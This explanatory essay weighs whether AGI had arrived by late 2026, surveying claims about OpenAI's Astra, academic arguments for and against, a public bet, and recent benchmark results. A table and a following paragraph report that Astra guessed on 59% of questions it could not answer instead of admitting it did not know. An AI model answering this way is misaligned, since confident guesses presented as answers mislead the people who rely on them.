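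Investors reacted little. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day. The economist Basil Halperin told her that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be a better signal, because each extra percentage point of expected growth should raise them by roughly a point. Astra hardly affected real rates. This suggests that investors didn't expect explosive economic growth, but they could have thought Astra was as intelligent as a person and still expected companies to adopt it slowly.

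### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which runs an AGI conference and journal, published an assessment of both executives' claims. Neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so the Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. It concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

The proposed tests have little in common. In Turing's imitation game, judges try to tell a machine's conversation from a person's. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also noted that nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

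Astra's results were uneven. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Even with tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on many subjects. It got nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, when it could keep its reasoning between moves, though ARC Prize said "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

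The Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. The distinction matters because AGI is supposed to be one system with many abilities, and a company could have the world's best system for each task without having any system that can do more than one.

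### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. They argued that the language models of the time could already do things their developers hadn't directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that people confuse generality with high skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely write. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task for machines but not for people, since some people who lose language after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

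The distinction is useful, but generality can't be completely independent of skill. A program that answered every question with random words would cover every subject, but nobody would call it intelligent. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored zero in four of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. It could discuss almost anything, but it had a much narrower range of abilities than a person.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued for the same conclusion in *Nature* in early 2026, when better models were available. They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they think people often demand more of machines than of one another. No individual is perfect or has mastered every field, and nobody has to make a revolutionary discovery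 to count as intelligent.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
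- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They concluded that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that few people reach the third. They also answered common objections by pointing to people with the same limitations. To the objection that models state falsehoods confidently, they replied that people have false memories. They argued that lacking a body doesn't rule out intelligence, since Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him less intelligent. Nor does needing far more data than a child, they argued, since a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year.

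Philosophers criticised these arguments in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin repeated Block's objection that a look-up table could give the right answers without being intelligent. Chen and colleagues had said that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, so we should judge machines the same way. Maudlin replied that we also know other people have human brains. He said a glance is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop, but not if many people have been working hard to make things that look like fruit.

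Maudlin is right that the origin of an answer is relevant evidence. But researchers can test a model more directly by giving it unsolved problems, because a look-up table can't contain a proof that nobody has found.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it an "anthropocentric bias" to require control of a body. They could reply that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, but they would then need a principled way to decide which human abilities count.

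Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues mistake good test results for general intelligence. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even photographs they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also compared how humans and language models judge the reliability of news sources. They often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement while the models remained confident.

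Some of this reply is now dated. It dismissed AI's success on open mathematical problems partly because some of those problems were obscure, and it said that models struggled with long tasks. Its criticism of overconfidence is less dated, at least for some models.

### The case that it isn't

Hassabis said in January 2026 that AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI. He thought they still needed to learn from a few examples, learn continuously, and improve at long-term memory, reasoning and planning (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He wasn't much impressed by systems solving open problems. He told Kantrowitz that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture was much harder than proving one, and that an AGI would have to be able to come up with one.

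This standard is difficult to apply even to a system that meets it. The eclipse observations that made general relativity famous came four years after Einstein published the theory. If an AI system proposed an equally important theory today, physicists might need years to recognise its importance.

LeCun, also at Davos, argued that language models have succeeded because "language is easy", and that they can't plan properly without a "world model" that predicts the consequences of actions. Astra's results weaken his argument. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote compact descriptions of each new game's objects and rules, then used them to plan its moves. But those games are far simpler than the physical world, and LeCun's best evidence was that nobody has a domestic robot.

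Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. But people don't meet this standard either, because it requires being better than a person. Bach has described a system better than both today's AI and people, but he hasn't shown that a system must be that good to count as AGI.

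Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. He thought it lacked a creative spark and couldn't keep learning. Doing only what Goertzel can do wouldn't put Astra below the human level, but the complaint about learning is more serious. Brockman answers that it doesn't matter whether a system learns by changing its weights or by writing notes, and that notes have worked far better than anyone expected. Notes are a reasonable substitute for remembering facts, but it's less clear that they can replace practice, since people can't learn to ride a bicycle just by reading a description of how to do it.

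Marcus referred Huang to ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage left out tasks that need a robot, and agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that AI doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. If AI does so by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000.

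| Expected of | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
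| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Someone who could do every task on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do would score six. Scoring eight therefore requires at least two of the last four tasks, and perhaps nobody in history could have managed it. Forrester similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. The bet is a good test of whether AI has clearly passed the human level, but failing it wouldn't show that AI is below that level.

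### Strengths and weaknesses in late 2026

The evidence has grown since the September argument. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI chooses experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* in November.

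| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Used computation for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task |
| November 2026 | Claude, guided by Alpöge | Proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at controlling a simulated humanoid robot |
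| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know |

The proof is the strongest evidence here. Many of the best mathematicians of the past 167 years had failed to prove the hypothesis, and a computer has checked every step of the proof. The proof doesn't meet Hassabis's standard, because Bernhard Riemann supplied the conjecture and Alpöge guided the work until near the end. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI only recombines easy ideas in neglected areas of mathematics.

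*TasteVal* bears more directly on Hassabis's objection, since choosing what to try next is part of scientific creativity. But its eight tasks all come from AI research, where experiments are computer programs and results arrive quickly, while a biologist may wait months for a result.

The two weaknesses differ in how much they reveal about AI in general. Most people can walk across a room and pick up a cup without thinking, so 61 successes in 100 is poor, although the model wasn't built to control robots. The guessing is a fault of particular models. In October, Artificial Analysis had measured a guessing rate of just 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so developers can evidently build a model that usually admits when it doesn't know the answer.

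These systems can handle a very wide range of intellectual tasks, which is enough for AGI in the loosest sense, but they haven't matched people at everything people can do. The two successes in the table belong to Anthropic's models and the two weaknesses to OpenAI's, so the results don't describe a single system.

### An incoherent idea or a vague one?

One explanation for the disagreement is that AGI never had a definite meaning. *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the bigger problem with Chen and colleagues' commentary is the question they ask, and points out that they slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran noted on Daily Nous that Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, but doubted that Turing would have applied it to intelligence.

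Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a different explanation. He compares progress towards AGI to driving from New York to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The driver doesn't need to know exactly where the region begins until they get close, because the directions are the same for more than two thousand miles. Brockman's experience fits this comparison. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it had turned out to be "this blurry thing".

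The dates support Irving too. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI had arrived by 2023, while Hassabis said in May 2026 that it was at most about four years away. Their dates differ by roughly seven years, about a tenth of the time since researchers founded the field in 1956. For most of that time, choosing one definition over the other would have made no difference to anyone's plans.

A vague concept can still be coherent. The word "bald" is useful even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold for AGI would be arbitrary, but everyone agrees that a pocket calculator isn't AGI and that a machine able to do everything people can do would be.

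People disagree about which systems are closer to AGI, as well as where its threshold lies. Suppose that one system can do most office work but forgets everything overnight, while another learns continuously but is only a mediocre employee. The first is closer by the definition in OpenAI's charter, but Hassabis might well consider the second closer. "The Bay Area" is similarly imprecise as a destination, since a driver in San Jose has arrived but is still about a hundred miles from Santa Rosa.

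Irving's comparison explains why the term "AGI" worked for decades and why it works badly now. A forecaster in 1990 could reasonably ask when AGI would come, but a government or company in 2026 needs to ask about a particular ability, because the different meanings of AGI now lead to different answers.

### When machines become the evidence

Hassabis called the brain the only known existence proof of general intelligence. If Chen and colleagues are right, AI is now a second. Either way, machines have already conversed, written software and proved a great theorem, so the brain is no longer needed to show that a machine can do these things.

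AI systems are also better evidence than the brain that machines can have those abilities, because engineers have built these systems, they run on ordinary digital chips, and their developers know how much computation the training took.

The human brain is still the only example of some abilities, such as learning a language from as few words as a child hears, or learning a new trade over months of practice while also being able to cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen. Nobody has built a machine that combines these abilities, so the argument that one must be possible still relies on the example of the brain.

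AI's success at mathematics also gives little indication of when it will be able to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Anyone clever enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis could presumably learn to do so, because people acquire such practical skills long before they can do advanced mathematics, whereas in machines mathematical ability has come first.
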